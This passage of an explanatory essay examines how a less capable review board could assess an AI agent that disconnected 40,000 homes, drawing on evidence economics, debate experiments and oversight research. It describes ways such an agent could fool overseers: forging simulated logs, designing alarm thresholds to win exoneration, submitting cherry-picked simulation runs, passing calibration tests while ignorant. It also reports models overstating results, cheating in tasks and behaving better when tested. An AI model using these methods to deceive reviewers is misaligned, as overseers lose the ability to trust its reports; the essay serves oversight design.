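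A more capable party can probably fake most kinds of evidence more cheaply, so a growing capability gap is likely to shrink the evidence cost gap. The effect on compliance could also be sudden. As the cost of faking falls from $140,000 to $121,000, a firm facing a large enough fine still complies. At $119,000 it cheats, but the regulator sees no change because the firm presents the same evidence as before.

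### Repairing the gap

The regulator could punish forgery separately. Sanchirico counts any expected punishment for lying as part of the cost of faking, so a penalty can restore the gap. If the firm can produce a fake for $60,000, a regulator that detects 5% of forgeries would have to impose an extra penalty of $1.2 million on each one it detects to raise the expected cost to $120,000. If it detects only 0.5%, the penalty would have to be $12 million. But the regulator has to prove the forgery, which again depends on evidence that somebody might fake. Sanchirico also doubts that such penalties have much effect at present, because prosecutors seldom charge anyone with perjury in civil cases, even though one he quotes described it as very common there.

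The regulator could also ask for more evidence. In Sanchirico's example, one piece of evidence costs an honest firm $10,000 and a dishonest one $100,000. Asking for two pieces doubles the difference from $90,000 to $180,000, but it also doubles the honest firm's costs to $20,000. He therefore thinks regulators should not insist on evidence that is nearly impossible to forge. For example, an office that issues driving licences asks for a passport and an old licence, not a DNA test and several witnesses.

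Requiring more evidence works badly against a skilled forger. Suppose complying costs a firm $100,000, and each piece of evidence costs $10,000 to produce honestly and $30,000 to fake. Requiring five pieces is enough to offset the savings from not complying, because faking them costs $100,000 more than producing them honestly. An honest firm spends $50,000 on them. If the cost of faking drops to $12,000 a piece, the regulator needs 50 pieces, and the honest firm spends $500,000. If faking evidence costs less than producing it honestly, every extra piece makes cheating more attractive. This could easily happen with AI, since an honest report might require a week of physical tests, while an agent could invent the results in seconds.

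### Which evidence is hard to fake

Sanchirico (2000), in *Games, Information, and Evidence Production*, considers why courts trust the kinds of evidence they do. Three honest eyewitnesses agree because they saw the same event, whereas three false witnesses need coaching to stay consistent under cross-examination and want payment for their time and risk. Similarly, an expert costs more to hire if the opinion a party needs is unusual or contradicts what the expert believes. Sanchirico is more skeptical of recordings, arguing that anyone who understands a technology well enough to invent a new form of proof probably understands it well enough to manipulate the results.

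An AI agent might be able to keep a false story consistent without much effort. Someone who made up a table of voltages by hand would probably get some of them wrong, and an engineer could notice. But the agent could use its simulation of the grid to simulate a more dangerous evening than the real one and save the output as its log. The false readings would obey the same equations as true ones, so an engineer might find no contradictions within the log.

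The regulator also has to know beforehand how much it costs to fake each kind of evidence. Sanchirico doesn't think this is a serious problem, because the regulator needs to know only how compliance generally affects the cost of evidence, not what a particular firm did. It can ask every firm in the industry, and each has little reason to lie, because its answer is one of many and it may never face a hearing. This argument fails for an agent that runs an entire grid, because there are no other firms to ask and the agent would certainly be judged under the system its answers helped design.

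A less capable regulator could pay people, or other AI systems, to try to forge the evidence. If they succeed for $60,000, the regulator knows that faking it costs at most $60,000 and can stop relying on it. If they fail, the regulator has learned much less, because the agent under review may be better at forgery than they are. The regulator may do better to look for evidence that is hard to fake for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A skilled enough agent could forge an entry in its own database, but to alter a sealed meter in another company's building it would also need someone with a key.

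If the regulator does know the cost of faking, it can take that cost into account when designing the test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests whose inputs the party can secretly manipulate. Its leading example is a car whose software reduces emissions only during tests. In the United States, manufacturers do most of this testing themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits their data and retests some vehicles.

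Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best test often sets a stricter limit than the one the regulator wants to enforce. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true limit is 80 grams of pollutant, approval is worth $10 million to the manufacturer, and each gram it hides costs $1 million. The regulator sets the test limit at 70 grams. If a car emits 78 grams, its manufacturer has to hide 8 and will pay $8 million to do so, because approval is worth more. If a car emits 82 grams, its manufacturer would have to hide 12, which would cost more than approval is worth. Every car that meets the true limit therefore passes, in some cases because its manufacturer cheated, and every car that exceeds it fails.

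Subtracting a margin from the test's limit to offset faking stops working when faking is cheap. If hiding a gram costs $100,000, the regulator would need a margin of 100 grams, which would put the limit below zero. The best test then has to pass some dirty cars or reject some clean ones. If faking is free, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the test gives the regulator no useful information unless the regulator can detect the faking.

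### Choosing what to record

A party that chooses how evidence will be gathered can gain a great deal without hiding or forging anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works and revises her beliefs correctly. The prosecutor can still get her to convict 60% of defendants when both know that only 30% are guilty.

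The same arithmetic applies to a party that wants a judge to clear it. Suppose its conduct is reasonable with probability 0.3, and the judge exonerates if she thinks this probability is at least 0.5. With no evidence, she never exonerates. With a test that always reveals the truth, she exonerates 30% of the time. The party does best with a test that always gives a favourable result when its conduct was reasonable and also gives one with probability 3/7 when it was not. In 100 typical cases, the results are:

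| Result of the test | Reasonable conduct | Unreasonable conduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After a favourable result, the probability that the conduct was reasonable is 30/60, or 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to exonerate. She therefore exonerates the party in 60 cases out of 100 and is wrong in 30 of them. She knows this, but she can't tell which 30, and she would be wrong just as often if she condemned the party in all 60. The unfavourable results don't leave the party worse off, because without a test the judge would have condemned it anyway.

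The grid agent could do this by setting the level of spare generating capacity below which the system records an alarm. It could choose a level at which the alarm sounds before every necessary disconnection and before three in seven of the unnecessary ones. Each alarm would be genuine, and the agent would report all of them. The board would clear every disconnection that followed an alarm, and it could not do better even if it knew how the alarm worked.

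For the test in the table, *p* is about 43% and *q* is zero, so a penalty of 1.75 times the gain would deter misconduct, which is better than the malpractice system managed. But the party can use a weaker test if the judge already trusts the party more. When conduct is reasonable 45% of the time, the party's best test clears it in 90 cases out of 100, *p* rises to 82%, and the penalty has to be 5.5 times the gain. At 50% or above, the judge exonerates the party without any evidence, and no penalty deters misconduct. A good reputation therefore reduces both what the party has to prove and its incentive to keep behaving well. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model treats the share of good conduct as fixed, so it doesn't show where this process would end.

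The judge can protect herself by demanding more certainty. If she exonerates only when she is 90% sure, the party can win at most 33 cases in 100, and *p* falls to about 5%. The party still gains a little by designing the test. Robertson finds the same for the prosecutor, whose persuasion increases convictions even if the judge is extremely averse to convicting an innocent person, provided the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that aversion.

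The 60% figure is also the most the party can get from a judge who understands the test. A less capable board might believe that the alarm sounds before only one in seven unnecessary disconnections. It would then be about 75% confident after each alarm, and until somebody noticed, the agent could win every case by setting the alarm to sound every time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the party designs the test before anyone knows the truth and cannot conceal the result. But after a disconnection, the agent may already know whether it was justified, and it may be able to run several tests and show the board only one. In *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026) work out what the adjudicator should ask of a party in this position. In the general version of their model, the party first states its case, and the adjudicator then tells it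 which test to run and which of the results to present.

The order matters for the agent's simulation of the blackout. Suppose a disconnection was unnecessary, but each simulation with slightly different assumptions has a 10% chance of wrongly showing a blackout. If the agent runs 20 such simulations independently, there is about an 88% chance that at least one shows a blackout, and the agent can submit that one. If the board chooses the assumptions and the agent gets a single run, the chance is 10%. The board would need to know enough about grids to choose sensible assumptions, but not as much as the agent knows.

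### Records the grid agent does not control

How far the board can trust a record depends on who made it and who has kept it since. If the agent manages its own data and other companies manage theirs, the board's evidence might look roughly like this:

| Evidence | What the agent could do to it |
|---|---|
| Log of readings | Delete entries and blame a faulty sensor, replace them with simulated ones, or choose how often to save them |
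| Forecasts and reasons from before the disconnection | Omit forecasts that showed little danger, write reasons to please the board, or choose when alarms sound |
| Simulation of the blackout | Run many and submit one, or change the inputs |
| Household electricity meters | Very little, if another company collects the data |
| Power stations' own output records | Very little, but it may have given the stations their instructions |
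| Frequency recorded in a neighbouring region | Nothing after the event, unless it can break into the neighbour's systems |

Independent recordings of grid frequency are particularly useful for checking the agent's log. Regions connected by an alternating-current grid share almost the same frequency, which falls when demand exceeds generation. Anyone can measure it from an ordinary wall socket. If the agent's log shows the frequency dropping sharply at 6:40 and the neighbour's recorder shows it steady, the log is wrong. To hide the discrepancy, the agent would have to alter every independent recording, including some it might not know about.

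Physical laws also connect readings in different places. The power that flows into a substation must equal the power that flows out, apart from small losses. If the agent exaggerates the load on one line, it has to change the readings for the lines around it, and eventually for a line or power station whose owner has a separate meter. The agent can use a simulation to make its false readings agree with one another, but not with a meter it has no access to. Even a few independent meters could therefore make the other readings much harder to fake, especially if the agent does not know which of those meters the board will check. An opponent with its own evidence would make faking harder still.

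The board has to pay for such checks and may become unwilling to. In their survey, Ben-Porath and colleagues discuss adjudicators who can verify a claim at a cost instead of waiting for the party to prove it. Once the threat of a check makes everyone honest, every check confirms what the adjudicator already expected and looks like a waste of money. An adjudicator free to skip the checks will skip them, and the parties, expecting this, will lie. The board should therefore commit before the winter to comparing the agent's log with outside recordings after every disconnection, or after a fixed share of them chosen at random.

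Outside recordings could show that demand was exceeding supply across the whole region, but they might miss a blackout that began when one line overloaded, since that may barely affect the frequency. The only sensors on that line might belong to the agent. No meter recorded what would have happened if the homes had stayed connected, so the board would still need a simulation, though someone other than the agent could run it using data that the agent did not supply.

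The agent can also influence the grid. If it failed to start a reserve power station at four o'clock, there might be a real shortage by half past six. Every independent meter would then show a shortage that made the disconnection necessary, so the board would have to examine what the agent did in the afternoon as well as in the evening.

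## Opposing experts and competing AI systems before a weaker judge

A judge rarely has to catch a misleading party alone, because the party's opponent usually wants to expose it. If the households that lost power had an expert as capable as the grid agent, the board might only need to hear both and decide which had the better case. Economists have worked out when hearing both sides leads a weak judge to the right answer, and AI researchers are running experiments in which AI systems argue opposing sides.

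### When the contest corrects the judge

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, describe a jury that is biased from the start and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has shown it only a favourable selection. In their model, this jury still reaches the same decision as a fully informed one, provided both sides choose to produce evidence.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A hospital and a patient are fighting over $128,000, and the jury divides it in proportion to the number of favourable test results each side presents. Each test costs $1,000, and 75% of tests would favour the hospital. Since each side shows the jury only the results it likes, a favourable result costs the hospital about $1,333 on average and the patient $4,000. Both keep testing until another favourable result would cost more than it would gain them, which happens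 when the hospital has 18 and the patient has 6. The jury therefore gives the hospital 75% of the money, which is the correct share.

Suppose the jury starts with a prejudice in the patient's favour worth four results. The patient then saves money by producing only two results, and the count, including the prejudice, is still 18 to 6. But if the prejudice is worth ten results, the patient produces none, the hospital produces about 21, and the hospital's share of the count falls to 68%.

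The jury gets the right answer because favourable evidence is cheaper for the side that is right, much as in Sanchirico's evidence cost gap. The jury's success also depends on a test costing both sides the same. Suppose only 25% of tests favour the grid agent, but the agent can run one for $100 while its opponent pays $1,000. A favourable result then costs the agent an average of $400 and the opponent $1,333. The agent ends up with about 77% of the results, so a jury that simply counts them would get the case badly wrong.

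Human opponents are often unequal too. Researchers writing for ProMarket argue that defendants in American class actions will outspend plaintiffs on experts, and that courts should appoint their own experts more readily.

### Experts who always disagree

Yee (2008), in *Dueling experts and imperfect verification*, studied a judge who sometimes mistakes good evidence for bad and bad evidence for good. Each expert presents good evidence if it supports their side, and otherwise fabricates evidence. The experts therefore always contradict each other, but the judge still receives any good evidence available because one of them presents it. Yee also found that the experts' quality makes no difference to the verdict.

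This depends on good evidence being available to the side it favours. If only the grid agent has the sensor data that would condemn it, the households' expert cannot show that data to the board. The judge must also recognise good evidence. Suppose a judge classifies each piece correctly 80% of the time, independently, and tosses a coin when both sides' evidence looks equally good. That judge reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. A judge who classifies evidence correctly only 55% of the time reaches the right verdict 55% of the time, which is little better than chance even though the contest has produced the good evidence.

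### Rival explanations of the same evidence

Sometimes both sides have the same records but interpret them differently. In merger cases, for example, opposing economists build rival models to predict prices. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) analyzes what each side will claim in such a contest. A more extreme claim is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does.

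If the court could always tell which explanation fits the evidence better, both sides would offer the best explanation, because either could beat the other's exaggeration with a slightly more accurate account. When the court sometimes makes mistakes, exaggeration can succeed, and the side with the weaker evidence exaggerates more.

In their main example, damages range from 0 to 1, which we can read as millions of dollars. The evidence best supports an award of $349,000. The plaintiff claims $507,000 and the defendant $253,000. The court has to choose one of the two claims, and it chooses the plaintiff's 43% of the time. The average award is therefore about $362,000, only $13,000 too high, but each individual award is either $158,000 too high or $96,000 too low.

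The evidence here favours the defendant, so the plaintiff also chooses a model in which evidence varies widely. In effect, the plaintiff argues that the evidence doesn't prove much, which Froeb and colleagues call an "obfuscation strategy". An agent that had cut off 40,000 homes for no good reason might similarly tell the board that grids are too unpredictable to draw conclusions from one evening's readings.

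The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing explanations, or as the evidence grows. If the court can do no better than toss a coin, neither side has any reason for restraint, so the plaintiff claims the full $1 million, the defendant offers nothing, and the average award is $500,000. A wider capability gap would move the board closer to tossing a coin.

Froeb and colleagues assume that everyone has all the evidence and that both sides are equally good at building models. The grid agent would have more of the evidence than most opponents and would be better at building models.

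### Why a good forecasting record may prove little

A board that can't follow either side's explanation might look at both sides' past forecasts instead. Checking the agent's forecasts against the meters seemed one of the few things a much less capable board could do well. But a forecaster that knows how the board will check its record can tailor its forecasts to pass.

Suppose the agent says a blackout had a 30% chance of happening. If the board wants to reject an honest expert no more than 5% of the time, it can't reject this forecast based on one evening. If the forecast is correct, there is a blackout 30% of the time and none 70% of the time, so both outcomes are too common to justify rejecting it.

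With a longer record, the board could check whether the average forecast matches how often the event occurred. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how someone who knows nothing about the event can pass this test. The forecaster adds up its past forecasts, subtracts the number of times the event happened, and forecasts 50% if the result is zero, 100% if it is negative and 0% if it is positive. The result always stays within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 evenings the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency, whatever happened.

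The board would soon notice that the event often didn't happen when the forecast was 100%. It could therefore require the event to occur on about 30% of the evenings when the agent said 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. Forecasters who pass this stricter test are called calibrated. But Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass it too, by choosing some forecasts at random.

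Olszewski and Sandroni proved that the problem is general. Suppose a test uses only the forecasts made so far and the events that followed, and passes anyone who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time. Someone who knows nothing can then pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like, however long the record. A board could demand more by making the forecaster state in advance what it would predict in every possible situation. Some tests of this kind eventually catch ignorant forecasters. But *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that an ignorant forecaster can put off rejection for any number of periods it chooses beforehand, and can therefore pass any test that ends by a fixed date.

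The proof treats the test as a game:

1. Nature chooses the probabilities of future events, and the forecaster chooses a theory to announce. The forecaster wants to pass the test, and Nature wants it to fail.
2. If the forecaster knew Nature's choice, it could announce the true probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time, since the board designed the test to pass honest experts.
3. Nature gains nothing by choosing at random between several sets of probabilities. The mixture is just another set of probabilities, which the forecaster could announce.
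4. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, the forecaster does almost as well without knowing Nature's choice, as long as it can choose its theory at random. Some random way of choosing theories therefore passes almost 95% of the time, whatever Nature does.

The proof shows that a winning strategy exists but not that it is easy to find. The forecaster also has to know the test, although a very capable agent might guess what the board would check.

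Some track records are still useful. Goldman's astronomer predicts the day of an eclipse, and a single failure would discredit him. The agent takes a similar risk when it predicts the load on a line an hour ahead to within a few megawatts. It takes much less risk when it forecasts a 30% chance of a blackout, which is the forecast the board most needs to check.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

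Adding a second forecaster can make it much easier to detect an ignorant one. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a test that uses the occasions when, for example, one expert said 40% and the other said 30%. The event can't have happened on both 40% and 30% of those occasions, so if the experts disagree often enough, at least one will fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run. If such an expert takes part, an ignorant one will fail unless the true probabilities belong to a set that is small in a technical sense.

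To tell 40% from 30% with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the board would need about 240 evenings on which the experts disagreed in this way. It might collect that many for routine events, such as demand exceeding some level, but not for blackouts.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, found a test that identifies within a fixed time which of two experts is informed. It compares the probabilities each expert gave to the events that happened. They explain that the minimax argument fails against an informed rival, who knows which probabilities Nature actually drew. An ignorant forecaster can no longer treat Nature's random choice as a single average set of probabilities, because its rival will make better forecasts than the average.

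Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one of the experts is informed. A stricter test by Feinberg and Stewart can catch ignorant experts even when nobody is informed, but it may also reject some honest ones, and it works only if the experts choose their forecasts independently. Experts who coordinate can "act as one" and pass. Two copies of an AI model might do this without agreeing to.

The board could also be the second forecaster. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), the tester starts with beliefs about which probabilities are likely and updates them as events unfold. An expert passes only if its forecasts eventually outperform the tester's and don't become almost identical to them too quickly. According to the tester's beliefs, an ignorant expert has no chance of passing. An honest expert can fail if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without help, but then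 the tester hardly needs an expert.

This guarantee depends on the tester's beliefs being sensible, and in theory it needs an unlimited record. No test works for every set of beliefs, either. For example, if the tester considers two possibilities equally likely and rules out all others, an ignorant expert can pass about half the time by guessing. The grid board could still use the basic idea by running a simple forecasting program of its own and giving the agent credit only for doing better than the program.

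Olszewski and Sandroni consider another solution, in which the tester rejects theories that too often forecast probabilities close to 50%. This can expose ignorant forecasters, but it would also fail an honest expert if the true odds were about even.

### Debate before people and weaker AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker AI system decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found weaker and less consistent benefits when judges could see everything the debaters saw.

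*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of experiments, with 507 people and eight AI models as judges. The questions came from ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the people started with a false general belief about the topic.

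| Judge and set-up | Correct before | Correct after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people voting after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
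| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

(The *p*-value here is the usual measure of statistical significance, not the probability of false exoneration.)

Unlike consultancy, debate made human judges more accurate, but the gain is less impressive given how low they started. The debate group began at 41%, ten points below the consultancy group and well below chance, so random guessing would have raised its accuracy to 50%. Its final accuracy was 57.6%, only 7.6 points above chance.

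Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but this result has no statistical support. People who read one debate and then answered a different question on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, with a *p*-value of 1.0 and a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%, which includes the rate expected from guessing.

The results for AI judges are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved, and so did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the researchers instructed them to start with particular beliefs. Most of the others didn't improve significantly, and Gemma-3-4B got much worse. Without such instructions, the larger AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so those tests provide little evidence about judges that lack the knowledge to answer for themselves.

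A human board could use two other findings. People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. In the combined debate and discussion groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, though these were only 28% of the total. Voting also worked well, but discussing the debate before deciding did not help. The board's members could therefore hear both sides, vote without conferring, and be cautious when the majority is not confident.

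### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this debate setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic, and with showing the judge only the solution. No model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, which makes the comparison fairer to consultancy than the one in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

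Debate did better than consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For these pairs, adding a critic led judges to approve wrong solutions (false exoneration) 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected right ones (false blame) about as often as under consultancy. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, probably because it gave the judge more advocacy but no independent check.

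The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges often stopped checking for themselves when they had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Instead, it summarised each side's argument and chose between them, as a jury might with two expert witnesses.

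Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But the pattern is plausible and gives the board a reason to treat an opponent's objections as claims to test. If the opponent says the agent could have rerouted power and spared 38,000 homes, the board should simulate that plan. It may lose most of the benefit if it only asks which side sounds more convincing.

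The critic's first statement produced almost all of the gain. Judges who also read the rebuttals gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. A board could therefore save time by asking for one independent critique and focusing on checking it. However, a judge can check the answer to a programming problem, at least in principle. It is less clear how well a critic would help with a question that no single test can answer, such as whether a line was about to fail.

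Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker AI system supervised a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given capability gap, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

### A persuasive agent against a human opponent

The households' lawyers might prefer to send a human expert to argue against the agent, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the expert could be less persuasive than the agent. In the first of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed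 for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

The researchers then invited the debaters back and let 43 of them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI system still won by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI system write at human length and speed. Before that, it had replied almost instantly with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54.

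A board could impose similar limits on both sides. This might remove much of an AI agent's advantage over a human opponent, but only if the advantage comes from the amount of information the agent can present. An agent that was also better at choosing its arguments would keep some of its advantage.

The experiments measured how far each side could move opinions on policy questions that had no correct answer, and nobody argued the opposing view. So the results don't show how often an AI agent could convince a board of something false while an opponent contradicted it. They do suggest that an unaided human would be a weak opponent in a written exchange with no limits.

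### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

An AI opponent could match the agent's speed and knowledge, but it might also share the agent's blind spots. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

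Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They also found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

Suppose an opponent with none of the agent's blind spots would find 80% of the agent's mistakes. If half of the agent's mistakes come from blind spots that the two systems share, the opponent will find only 40%. The board may then be worse off than with no opponent, because it will take the opponent's silence as a sign that the agent did nothing wrong.

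Carro and colleagues found signs of a similar problem among AI judges. After discussing a debate, panels of seven judges from five models improved in accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. In panels of three copies, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 18% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different made-up personalities, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

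### Finding an opponent for the grid agent

The simplest way to get an equally capable opponent is to run a second copy of the agent and ask it to criticise the first. Elasky and colleagues did much the same with their proposers and critics, and it often worked. But when the critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution instead of objecting to a good one. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could a general tendency to agree.

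A model from another company would probably be a better choice, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would be less independent than the board might hope. It could be somewhat weaker than the agent and still be useful, because finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than making the plan, and the opponent mainly has to know something that the board doesn't. A far weaker opponent would miss the flaws that only the agent could recognise, which are the ones the board is least likely to find without help.

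It may be harder to find an AI system whose interests oppose the agent's than to find one with enough ability. The households want compensation, so their human lawyer has a reason to look for mistakes. An AI system argues against the agent because somebody trained or instructed it to, and the board can't easily tell how hard it is trying. If the board rewards it for winning, it may learn to exaggerate, as the parties do in Froeb and colleagues' model. It would be safer to reward it for showing specific faults in the agent's conduct that the board can confirm, for example by pointing to a false sensor reading or a better plan that works in simulation.

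The board could also test the opponent by planting faults in old logs and counting how many it reports. If the opponent misses many, the board should not be reassured when it reports none in the real case. If it reports them all, the board has learned only that the opponent can and will report the kinds of faults that people know how to plant.

The opponent also needs records that the agent could not have altered. The operator may object to giving a rival company detailed data about the grid, for security reasons and because the data would reveal how the agent works. The operator could instead let the opponent run on the operator's computers under the board's control, but the operator would then be in charge of the machines meant to expose its own agent's mistakes.

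The board would do better to connect the opponent to the raw sensor data before the winter. The opponent could record forecasts every evening without seeing the agent's, and the board could compare both systems' forecasts with the meter readings on evenings without a disconnection. By January the board would know which system had been more accurate about demand and line loads. It would also have a second forecast from before the disconnection, when the opponent had no dispute to argue.

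## What reviewers can establish about an AI agent's past conduct

An opponent can tell the board where to look, but the board still has to establish what the agent did and what it knew when it cut off the 40,000 homes. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the underlying difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer scores an agent's actions, and the agent learns to take actions that score well. If the agent knows something the overseer doesn't, the overseer will sometimes give a bad action a high score, and the agent will learn to repeat it.

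Christiano's example is plagiarism. An overseer training a system to write original stories may be a better writer than the system, but the system has read far more and can copy a story the overseer has never seen. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the problem more formally. An agent takes an action *y* with true value *U*(*y*) and receives the overseer's score *B*(*y*). Pursuing the score is as good as pursuing the true value only if the agent cannot predict where the scores are wrong, which is difficult to arrange even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

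A review board that could never match an AI agent's ability might still judge the agent's conduct reasonably well if it could find out what the agent knew.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied how to get at that knowledge in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. People judge the AI's plans from the vault's camera images. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing the same images. The AI has to predict the effects of its own actions, so its internal calculations may well represent that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" based on what it knows.

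The obvious method is to train the AI to answer correctly in cases where people are sure of the answer. This could teach it either to report what it knows or to work out what a person looking at the images would believe and report that. Both habits get perfect scores in training, because people can only label the cases they understand. Their answers differ only when the camera is misleading, and by then nobody can tell which habit the AI learned.

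Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a proposed training method if they can find even one plausible way an AI might think that would lead the method to produce the wrong habit. But they make the problem easier by considering only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The center invited proposals in early 2022 and paid $274,000 for promising ideas, but none of them solved the problem.

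A solution would let the grid board ask the agent whether it had expected a line to fail, and believe the answer. The board would then know much of what the agent knew at the time, but people could still disagree about whether the disconnection was reasonable, even if they knew all the facts. An honest agent could also be wrong about the grid.

### The agent's own account

Until somebody finds a solution, the board has to treat the agent's account as a claim to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the models overstated these results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two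 unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had first worked on the questions rejected both results.

The reviewers in these studies had help that the grid board lacks. Epoch AI could compare a write-up with a measured gain, and Kirgis and colleagues could ask people who had already worked on the same question. Reviewers can report only the misstatements they can detect, so these cases don't show how often agents misdescribe work that nobody can check.

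The security startup Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on tasks, using 25 scenarios it designed. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. How often an agent cheats affects what a reviewer can conclude from the same evidence. Suppose a check flags 80% of the runs in which an agent cheated and 5% of the honest ones. If the agent cheats as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra did, there is about an 11% chance that it cheated in a flagged run. If it cheats as often as Grok 4.7 did, the chance is about 94%.

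Tests may understate how often a model misbehaves, because some models behave better when they recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's standard tests. When researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

An agent's account can also mislead because of how its developer trained it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to earn the approval of human raters, a standard method at the time. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. This made false exoneration more likely, since people with only a few minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

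Those models were far weaker than today's, but developers still train models on what graders approve. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites more recent joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as training went on. But Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model to convince a weaker checking program made its solutions easier for hurried people to check. Whether training helps or hinders reviewers therefore depends a good deal on what the developer rewards, which a board could ask about.

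### Written reasoning

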